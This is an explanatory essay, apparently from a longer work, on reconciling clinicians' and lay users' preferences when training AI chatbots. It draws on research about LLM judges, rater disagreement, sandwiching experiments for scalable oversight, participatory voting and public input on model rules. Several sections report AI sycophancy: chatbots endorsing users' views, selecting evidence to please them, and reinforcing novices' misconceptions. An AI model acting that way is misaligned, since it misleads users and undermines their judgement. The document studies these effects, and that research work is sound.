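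An automatic judge may be no better at representing users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge with access to people's personal details predicted only 59.6 per cent of their clear choices, and it picked the personalised reply much more often than they did. Ten of the participants repeated some of their choices three days later, and 74 per cent of their strong preferences stayed the same, so unstable answers account for only part of the judge's errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A team that used such a judge in place of its users would conclude that users prefer sycophantic answers.

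Replacing experts with an automatic judge is especially risky in a study that measures the gap between experts and users. Suppose users choose the more reassuring answer 70 per cent of the time and clinicians 40 per cent. If a judge replaces the clinicians and chooses that answer 65 per cent of the time, the measured gap shrinks from 30 points to 5. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) reports that language models and crowd workers tend to make the same mistakes. A judge can therefore agree with lay labels and still be wrong, so developers should test it against experts who agree well with one another.

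That test has to measure the judge and the clinicians in the same way. The invented developers could leave out one clinician at a time and check whether the judge matches the remaining clinicians at least as often as the omitted one does. The alt-test, a published procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, also compares the model with a group of them. According to *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), at least one model passed it on nine of ten datasets. However, passing on average isn't enough for a health service. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), combined language model judgements matched the majority of three experts in about 78 per cent of 200 cases. A judge with that rate of agreement could still be wrong about most of the emergencies.

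Once a judge has passed the test on whether a reply asks about fever, the chatbot's developers could reasonably let it check thousands of routine replies for that question. Clinicians should still rate emergencies, any criterion on which they disagree among themselves, and overall preference. Users should say for themselves what they prefer. The developers would also need to repeat the test on fresh human ratings whenever they change the judge, the rubric or the chatbot, because a judge that did well on the old replies may fail on new ones.

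## Finding out why experts and lay users differ

Suppose the measurements for the invented chatbot find 300 pairs of answers on which a user and a clinician made opposite choices. The right response depends on why they disagreed on each pair, so the developers shouldn't simply train on the clinicians' choices. If a user misunderstood the form, the developers need a better question. If she didn't know that a sudden headache can mean bleeding in the brain, someone should tell her and ask again. If she knows that and still prefers the calming answer, more information is unlikely to help, and someone has to decide whose view counts. Developers who mistake missing information for a difference in values will override users who would have agreed with the clinicians if they had known the facts, while those who make the opposite mistake will lecture users who already understand them.

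### Causes of disagreement in existing ratings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in two public collections of ratings. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers studied 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each collection and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes.

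| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
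| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because one disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than rater mistakes. More than 75 per cent of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request.

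That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can nearly always find a plausible reason for a disagreement. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the answers, but no class covers raters who clicked the wrong button or had no opinion, although the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues described would also produce disagreements. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new examples from each collection, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. The researchers also didn't divide the raters into experts and lay users, so the percentages can't be applied to clinicians and patients. The list of causes is still useful for checking the 300 pairs, because a dispute about bullet points can be settled without debating medical values.

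The feedback format can itself cause disagreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers, once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two or stating no preference. The same student's scores and choices agreed only 60 per cent of the time. Two different students using the same format agreed almost as often, at 54 per cent for scores and 59 per cent for choices.

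Most of these self-contradictions were mild, involving a shift to or from "no preference". The students reversed their choice outright only 12 per cent of the time. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the format and how much from the passage of time. But the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format overlapped by only about a quarter with those that did so in the other. The chatbot's developers should therefore check whether a headache answer still divides people in a different format before concluding that it is inherently divisive.

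A faulty question can also produce a consistent gap between groups, as when users take "helpful" to mean "calming" and clinicians take it to mean "likely to prevent harm". *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that comes from the data, the task and the raters, and notes that these sources interact. For example, ambiguous language can lead different groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways.

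Clearer instructions are the obvious remedy, but they can go too far. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe how researchers seeking high agreement in classifying television violence ended up placing *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll recommend removing disagreement on tasks with one observable answer, such as counting a name in a document, and keeping it where people must draw on their own beliefs. Checking whether a reply mentions fever is close to counting, but whether the reply is reassuring enough depends on the reader. A form that forced agreement on reassurance would hide what the developers wanted to learn.

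### Asking again, with and without reasons

An experiment can separate some of these causes. The invented developers divide the 300 pairs at random into three sets of 100 and send each pair back to the user who judged it, with no user judging more than one pair. Users with the first set choose again. Users with the second set first learn which answer the clinician chose, and users with the third set also read the clinician's reason, such as "Answer B asks about sudden onset because that can be a sign of bleeding."

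| What the user sees the second time | Users who switch to the clinician's choice | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The pair alone | 15 of 100 | (15, from noise) |
| The pair and the clinician's choice | 30 of 100 | 15, from deference |
| The pair, the choice and the reason | 55 of 100 | 25, from the reason itself |

The subtraction works because the pairs were assigned at random, so users in every row should be equally likely to change their minds without prompting. With only 100 pairs in each row, the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 26 points for deference and from 12 to 38 for the reason. Four times as many pairs would halve the width of both intervals.

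The developers should interpret the 15 points of noise with care, because they picked these pairs for being disagreements, and disagreements contain a disproportionate share of people's slips. Suppose users truly agree with clinicians on 700 of 1,000 pairs and press the wrong button a tenth of the time. The first round will show 340 disagreements, of which 70 are slips. If everyone answers again, 90 of those 340 will become agreements, which looks like progress. But 90 of the 660 apparent agreements will become disagreements, so the total will still be 340. The developers should therefore also ask again about some pairs on which the groups agreed. Re-asking shows which individual disagreements are unreliable, but doesn't by itself narrow the gap between the groups.

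Deference is harder to interpret than noise. A user is sensible to trust a clinician about the signs of bleeding. But if she switches answers merely because a clinician chose the other one, the switch adds no information about how much reassurance she wants. The developers can record her first choice as her preference and treat the switch as a sign that she will accept clinical advice.

The reason may also persuade users partly because a clinician gave it. The developers can test this by showing the same reason with another 100 disputed pairs, without mentioning clinicians. If 40 users switch, the reason accounts for 25 points above simple re-asking even without the clinician's authority. If only 18 do, the reason persuades people mainly because it comes from a clinician. Asking users whom they trust can't replace this comparison. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial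 intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people rated advice lower when the researchers attributed it to an AI system instead of a person, but the advice changed their judgement of a conflict about as much under either label.

Users may know things that clinicians don't, so the developers should also run the test in reverse. Otherwise they will conclude that only the users lacked information. Clinicians judge another 300 disputed pairs a second time, under the same three conditions, with the users' reasons taken from short interviews. Suppose 8 clinicians switch when they see the pair alone, 10 when they learn the user's choice, and 28 when they also read the user's reason. Learning the choice adds only 2 switches, so the clinicians hardly defer to users, but reading the reason adds 18. One user might have explained that the nearest surgery has no appointments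 for a fortnight, and another that she stops reading a long reply before she reaches the warning. Both reasons affect whether the clinicians' advice will work.

The 45 users who kept their choice after reading the reason may have different values, but the explanation may also have been unclear or unconvincing, or they may have known a fact that the clinician didn't. The developers need to ask them why they kept their choice.

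### Sandwiching: how far help can close the gap

Another way to estimate the effect of missing knowledge is to give lay people assistance and see how close they come to experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed such an experiment in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI model's abilities lie between those of lay people and experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the full design with Cotra's example of medical advice. People without medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they judge the results. The aim is to find methods of supervision that would still work once no expert can check the system.

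Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version at Anthropic. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering 100 difficult exam questions, or 100 questions about a long story they could consult for only five minutes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did far better unaided than the rest.

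Later work has been less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggest that people may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer otherwise. This can work well, as an invented example shows. If a person knows 40 of 100 answers and a model gets 70 per cent of the others right, together they score 82 without the person ever catching the model in an error. The model alone might score 70, and the person alone, guessing among four options, about 55.

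Recchia and colleagues then used questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. In one study, 192 participants questioned GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This brought no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In another study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false. The chatbot's developers could include arguments for both choices in their own test, because a user who reads only the clinician's reason may switch to the clinician's choice even when it is wrong.

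*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people rated whether statements were factually accurate, nine of them with some form of AI assistance. The model was more accurate than every form of human rating when its confidence was high, but less accurate than people when its confidence was low. That suggests splitting the work according to the model's confidence, as long as that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy on the questions that matter.

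Sandwiching is limited as a way to explain why experts and lay users differ, because it assumes that lay participants share the experts' aim and lack only skill or knowledge. If a fully informed user still prefers the calming headache answer, sandwiching treats that preference as a failure. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise direct a model to write a document, and an expert scores how well the result fits what the user intended. This avoids part of the problem, but someone still has to establish what the user intended.

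### Approval that parts from the user's interest

Users sometimes approve of answers that do not serve their own aims. Research from 2024 found that training a model on lay users' approval can raise approval without making the model's answers more correct. Experiments on sycophantic advice have since examined whether users benefit from the advice they approve of.

In an experiment that Cheng and colleagues first released in 2025, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return. Two further experiments, in which 1,605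 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma, gave results in the same direction.

The study makes a strong case that endorsement wins approval and changes people's judgement, but a weaker case that it does harm. In the written dilemmas, an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but nobody judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also compared the endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one, not with a neutral one or no chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise.

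In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. All three had identical instructions about tone, so that only their response to the user's views differed. Of 500 people who tried all three without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In a separate comparison, users rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information. A feedback form that asks about emotional support and information separately could therefore show differences that a single approval button would miss.

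For three weeks, 1,364 other people either discussed personal matters with one of the chatbots or had no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result is more a reason to follow users over time than proof of lasting harm.

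The conflict between what users approve of and what is in their interest is easier to see when a task has a right answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who looked for faults in machine learning programs with a chatbot's help. A highly sycophantic chatbot reinforced their misconceptions and led to poor results, yet most users didn't notice its sycophancy. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study also missed many endorsements in supportive replies.

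*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this can happen even if every statement is true and the user reasons perfectly. A sycophantic system picks examples that fit the user's theory, but the user treats them as a fair sample of the world. Suppose a user of the invented chatbot is 60 per cent sure that her headache comes from tension, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The chatbot mentions three facts, each twice as likely to be true if she is right as if she is wrong. The odds double three times to 12 to 1, so she is now 92 per cent sure. But if the chatbot would have found three supporting facts whatever the truth was, they should not have changed her confidence. Her informed approval of a reassuring answer would then rest on evidence selected to please her.

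Users may also rate accurate answers lower because they dislike the tone. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing false claims, the version told to put accuracy before agreement got 81.9 per cent of its answers right, compared with 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. In conversations with 200 real people about policy questions, the accuracy-first version scored lowest for respect and satisfaction. But the policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody was preferring a false answer to a true one. The instructions changed both the model's tone and how much it agreed with people, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which people disliked. If it was tone, the chatbot's clinicians could keep their warnings and word them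 more kindly.

The strongest evidence against a general alarm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 kinds, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people with opposing leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together among those who used the chatbot than among those who had none. On tasks with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Despite its bias, the chatbot apparently told people enough they hadn't considered to produce these effects.

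A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain also found that users rated a more sycophantic model no higher than the ordinary one. Users seem to like how much current models already agree with them and not to want much more. The results of Cheng and colleagues differ partly because their study had no group without a chatbot, and partly because a quarrel with a friend involves a person's self-image, which an investment decision seldom does. Health advice can resemble either case. The chatbot's developers should be most suspicious of approval when an answer tells users what they hope is true, and should ask those users to rate the answer again once they know the outcome.

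### Where experts misjudge users

Experts can also be wrong about what users want. Medical researchers have often found differences between patients' preferences and physicians' estimates of them. A physician may know a treatment's likely result very well and still misjudge how much a particular patient minds its side effects. If the clinicians write their own estimate of users' wishes into the chatbot's goal, an apparent conflict between the two groups may come from errors in that estimate.

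Researchers who study behaviour make similar mistakes about how people respond to advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers from the social and computer sciences to predict their results. Of these, 82.3 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings, the opposite of what happened. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones. Predicting an average effect in unfamiliar experiments is a different skill from knowing one's own patients, but these results show that even when experts broadly agree about users, the users still need to be asked.

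The developers in the invented example can measure this error with little effort. Before seeing any user ratings, each clinician predicts what share of users will prefer the calmer answer in each of 50 pairs. If the clinicians predict 75 per cent on average and the true figure is 55, they have overestimated users' preference for calmer answers by 20 points and may have made the rubric stricter about tone than it needed to be. The developers should also compare the predictions pair by pair, because a clinician can get the average right but be wrong about which answers users find calming.

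### Authority over facts and authority over ends

A common rule for settling the remaining disagreements is to defer to experts on facts and means, and to users on their own goals. For example, a clinician knows what a sudden headache can indicate and which action would help, but the user decides how much worry or inconvenience she will accept to avoid a rare danger.

A simple calculation shows how the rule divides one decision. Let p be the chance that a headache is dangerous, H the harm that prompt care would prevent, and c the cost of a needless trip to hospital. Advice to go is roughly worthwhile when

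p × H > c, or equivalently p > c/H

The clinicians' expertise covers p, the chance of an emergency, and much of what determines H, the harm of missing one, such as the chance that treatment works. The user judges how bad that harm and the trip would be for her. Suppose the clinicians put p at 1 in 500 and consider a missed emergency 1,000 times as bad as a wasted trip. Since 1/500 is greater than 1/1,000, they favour advising the trip. One user agrees with their weighting but believes the chance of an emergency is 1 in 10,000, so the correct figure should change her mind. Another accepts 1 in 500 but would lose a day's pay, and considers a missed emergency only 100 times as bad as a wasted trip. Since 1/500 is less than 1/100, repeating the medical facts will not make her agree.

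The developers can test whether a dispute fits the rule by asking both groups about p and c/H separately. If a user changes her choice after learning the clinicians' estimate of p, the dispute was about a fact. If she accepts the estimate and keeps her choice, the dispute is probably about ends. Few people can put a number on c/H, so it is easier to ask how many needless trips they would accept to catch one emergency. The answers may depend on the wording, so they need the same stability checks as any other rating.

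Users know some facts that experts may not, such as their own symptoms, their working hours and whether they can get an appointment. The choice of means is also not purely technical, because a phone call and a night in a waiting room may lead to the same diagnosis, but the night in the waiting room is much harder on the patient. The rule works better if each group has authority over the facts it is in a position to know, and if users can reject a means because of what it would demand of them.

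Users have a right to choose risks for themselves, but not for other people. A user with a fever may want to hear that she can visit her grandmother in a care home, but the visit could also put the other residents at risk. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or that person's point of view. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic ones. The other person could not rate the replies, so for questions like these, developers need a way to consider the interests of people who never use the system.

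Goals that users later regret are a harder case because the earlier and later wishes belong to the same person. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the reflective self in their model, which would support giving more weight to what users say a week later. But people also regret sound decisions that turned out badly. A user who stayed at home with a headache and turned out to be seriously ill will wish the chatbot had frightened her, while thousands who stayed at home and recovered may be glad it didn't. The developers should therefore survey a random sample of users, whatever happened to them, and ask whether the advice was right given what anyone knew at the time.

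Experts can also present a professional norm as if it were a fact. A clinician might say that a chatbot must never name a likely cause for a symptom. She may be predicting that people who are told "probably tension" will wait too long to seek care, which the developers can test by comparing how soon people seek care after answers that name a cause and answers that don't. She may instead be expressing a view about who is entitled to diagnose, or a worry about being sued. To find out, the developers can ask her what result would change her mind. If she says none would, she may still have a good reason for the norm, but her medical knowledge doesn't settle the question, and users are entitled to dispute the norm.

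## Reaching an agreed goal before training

Some disputes about the invented chatbot will remain even after clinicians and users have shared all their facts. Suppose most clinicians still think it should never name a likely cause for a symptom, while most users still want to hear one. The developers could train on a weighted mix of both groups' ratings, but they might get a chatbot that neither group wants. If the groups talk first, they may find a rule that both accept, such as naming a likely cause only after the user has answered questions about warning signs. If they can't, they can at least agree on how to decide.

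### When agreement is worth the time

Reaching agreement can take months, so a team should save it for questions that need one answer for everybody. Users can each choose their own setting for reply length, so that doesn't require agreement. The group probably does need to agree on whether the chatbot may name a cause, if the clinicians are to stand behind the service. The time is easier to justify when the system will repeat a decision thousands of times, or when the people affected can refuse to cooperate. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software for setting school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. The community objected, and the city never adopted the schedule.

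Talks are a poor use of time if nobody with authority intends to act on them, or if an experiment could settle the matter. They also shouldn't delay urgent repairs. If the chatbot tells people with signs of meningitis to rest, the developers should stop it from giving that advice the same day and let the groups discuss the permanent wording later.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

Lee and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose who received each donation, and volunteers drove it there. About 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations, often because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but many donors are in wealthier areas,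 so the food tends to stay there.

The project had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. They were the three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each first built a model of their own judgement. The researchers had drawn eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. A program learned from these choices how much weight the person gave to each factor, much as a reward model learns from comparisons.

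Fifteen participants then wrote their own rules by assigning points to the factors, and tried the rules on a few pairs. This exposed some inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing his rule that size shouldn't matter. Afterwards, thirteen people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the program could relearn their weights.

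Finally, each of the 15 participants saw both models as unlabelled graphs, and the cases on which the models disagreed, then chose the model that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule. For the 14 participants with results, the learned models matched an average of 83 per cent of answers on 50 new comparisons, and the written rules matched 78 per cent.

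Not everyone chose between the written rule and the learned model by accuracy. One man chose his written rule although it matched 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model matched 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. An employee chose the learned model because she judged travel time more important in practice. She had given it priority when she compared recipients and pictured real deliveries, but her written rule favoured poorer areas. If the developers of the invented chatbot used only one of these methods, they would settle such conflicts for people without telling them.

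### Deciding how much each vote weighs

For every new donation, each person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With m options, the option ranked k-th receives m - k points. Ordinary reward models in effect follow the same rule by default, but in Pittsburgh the researchers explained the rule to the participants and asked whether every group should have an equal say.

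All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, their proposals gave 46 per cent of the vote to the organisation's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. They reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors had no further part in it after the food left their premises.

An invented donation shows how the votes combine. One possible recipient is near the donor, one is far away in the poorest area, and one is between them in both distance and poverty. From first to last, staff rank them near, middle, far; recipients and volunteers rank them far, middle, near; and donors rank them middle, near, far. Each vote gives two points to its first choice and one to its second.

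| Group | Votes | Points for near | Points for middle | Points for far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients and volunteers | 43 | 0 | 43 | 86 |
| Donors | 11 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | 111 | 86 |

The middle option wins, although only donors put it first. This kind of compromise puzzled some participants when they tried the real system. The top twelve recommendations often left out every group's first choice, and seven people asked to see those first choices as well.

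Staff have the most votes in this example but still don't get their way. Three employees shared 46 votes, or about 15 each, while eight recipient organisations shared 24, or three each, so one employee counted for as much as five food pantries. The participants chose each group's share, but each person's influence also depended on how many people from their group had joined.

A vote on vote shares has the same problem. Suppose ten clinicians in the invented company propose an 80 per cent share for clinicians, and five users propose 50 per cent. The average over all 15 people is 70 per cent, but the average of the two groups' averages is 65 per cent. The company has to choose between these methods before it knows the answers. Otherwise, it could pick the method that gives the result it prefers.

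### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' real decisions and 42 for the algorithm. The algorithm also sent food to areas with higher poverty (a median rate of 21.6 per cent instead of 18.3) without increasing the typical distance.

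However, a program that picked recipients at random scored 32 on the same index. Ending the dispatchers' habit of choosing organisations they remembered would therefore have produced most of the gain in equality without any participation. The participants' models may explain the shift towards poorer areas, because random choice takes no account of poverty. The researchers didn't compare the result with an algorithm that the staff or developers had designed alone, so the simulation can't show that voting produced a better policy than ordinary design would have. The simulation also applied only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers faced.

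The effects on the people involved are easier to attribute to the process. Employees discovered they had been applying different standards to organisations of different sizes. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one gave travel time and recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suspected she had heard mainly from volunteers who complained.

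All the participants who discussed it said the process made the algorithm seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic to the organisation. But they were volunteers who had given hours to a project they presumably supported, and they were speaking to the researchers who ran it. One participant lost some trust in the organisation when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. This is a drawback of showing people one another's priorities, though her trust would have been less well informed if she hadn't seen them.

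### Choosing between outcomes

When people compare recipients one pair at a time, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants did with kidney patients, they judge each decision without seeing the combined effect of thousands of such decisions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked participants to choose between two sets of results for the whole US heart transplant system.

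Each set covered six outcomes that the researchers had worked out with clinical experts:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients on the waiting list who don't receive a heart
- the share of patients who receive a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from deprived areas
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

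In one question, option B meant 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from deprived areas. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The method assumes that a person values a set of outcomes by adding them up with fixed weights, which is called a linear utility function:

u(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + w6x6

Each x is an outcome scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and each w is that outcome's weight. The six weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Every answer rules out some combinations of weights. Suppose there are only two outcomes, life-years with weight w and waiting-list survival with weight 1 - w. If someone prefers an option that is 0.3 better on life-years to one that is 0.2 better on survival, then 0.3w > 0.2(1 - w), so w is more than 0.4. If she then chooses a gain of 0.3 on survival over a gain of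 0.2 on life-years, w must also be less than 0.6, which leaves a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

With six outcomes, the program chooses each question to split the remaining possibilities roughly in half. If 30 questions aren't enough, it switches to a list of millions of candidate weights, has the person rank a small sample, and discards every candidate that the ranking rules out. Participants answered about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

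Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this procedure estimates a person's weights to within a chosen distance, which they set at 0.05 after scaling each set of weights to a length of one. The proof assumes that the person has fixed linear weights and never answers inconsistently. In practice, when participants each answered ten new questions, their estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding "too close to call" responses. The errors could come from inconsistent answers or from values that a weighted sum can't express, such as a refusal to let survival fall below some minimum. Repeating some questions would help to distinguish these causes.

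### What the average hides

The researchers combined the individual functions by averaging their weights. If everyone's utility is linear, maximising the averaged function also maximises people's average utility. Averaging also preserves the guarantee, because if each person's estimated weights are within 0.05 of their true weights, the averaged weights are within 0.05 of the true average.

| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
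|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from deprived areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weights for hard-to-match patients have a standard deviation larger than their mean. Since no weight can be negative, a few people must have given these patients far more weight than the rest did. If 23 people had given them a weight of 0.04 and three had given them 0.56, the mean would be 0.10 and the standard deviation about 0.17, close to the real figures, and a policy that used the mean would reflect neither group's view.

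Even a simple average of people's weights depends on how the weights are scaled. The researchers describe averaging weights scaled to a length of one, meaning that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. The six weights of someone who values every outcome equally then add up to about 2.45, while those of someone who cares about only one outcome add up to 1. The person with balanced views therefore has more than twice the influence on the final shares. Scaling everyone's weights to add up to 1 before averaging would remove this difference.

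In simulations with data from 2019, a policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 95 per cent of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66 per cent for the current American rules. But simply giving each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92 per cent, so most of the improvement came from pursuing life-years rather than from the other five weights. They did affect particular patients, such as people from deprived areas, whose transplant rate was 66.2 per cent under the trained policy and 60.8 per cent under the simpler one. A team could also score the final policy with each participant's own weights to see whether averaging had left anyone worse off than before.

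The developers in the invented example could ask clinicians and users about outcomes in the same way. Per 10,000 conversations, version A of the chatbot catches 19 of 20 emergencies and sends 400 people to hospital needlessly. Version B catches 17 and sends 100 people needlessly. Anyone who chooses A accepts 300 extra needless trips to catch two more emergencies, or 150 for each. If clinicians usually accept 150 and users accept no more than 50, the groups can discuss that difference instead of arguing about the wording of a reply about a headache.

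### Asking the public about written rules

AI companies have tried broader participation, in which members of the public comment on rules the companies' specialists have written. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers merged similar statements, kept those with broad support and trained a model on the resulting list, which overlapped by roughly half with the rules Anthropic had written. Statements that divided people, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty, were left out, so the process was good at finding existing agreement but did not settle disputes. The researchers also decided how much support a statement needed.

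OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in response to some of the public's disagreements with it. In early 2025, the company described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and gave feedback. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, staff turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase, a news digest, reports that the lasting disagreements concerned limits on content and political engagement.

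OpenAI made the final decision in each case. A company responsible for a product may have good reasons to keep that power, and so may clinicians responsible for medical advice. But a company can easily adopt the suggestions that suit it and call the others infeasible. OpenAI released the survey data, so outsiders can check whether its account of the disagreements is fair.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate overall support for a rule to within about 3 percentage points, if the sample is random. The estimate for any one country is much less precise, with a margin of about 14 points if 50 of the participants live there. High average agreement can also hide a dispute over the few rules that matter most, because rules that most people endorse, such as one in favour of honesty, raise the average.

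People's views may change as they gain experience with the systems, and the Model Spec keeps changing too. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback of this kind. Asking the same core questions in each round would show whether public opinion or the document had changed.

### A shared language for trade-offs

People can't negotiate a goal that only the developers understand. In *Orbit*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe five months with a team of 50 people who built systems for ranking commercial products. Team members without a technical role often knew the customers well and noticed real faults, but they had only a vague idea of what the ranking model was meant to maximise. They asked for changes without knowing what those changes would make worse elsewhere. Engineers then had to translate each request into a change in the objective,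 and the exchange typically took weeks.

The program Orbit shows everyone involved the objectives and their weights. Yang and colleagues give the example of a product manager who sees that a search for "30 quart coolers" returns coolers of other sizes. In Orbit he finds that the model gives a weight of 3 to clicks, 2 to purchases and only 0.2 to purchases of exact matches. He tells the engineer that the last weight looks too small. She raises it to 1.5, which moves two coolers of the wrong size down the list. She also checks other searches and finds that exact matches matter most when the customer has named a quantity, so she adds an objective for those searches alone.

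A similar display could help the hypothetical clinicians and users. When a clinician asks for more warnings, everyone could see answer B rise above answer A for the headache question and a hospital warning appear in a reply about a paper cut. The clinician might then ask for more warnings only when certain symptoms are present, and users might not object.

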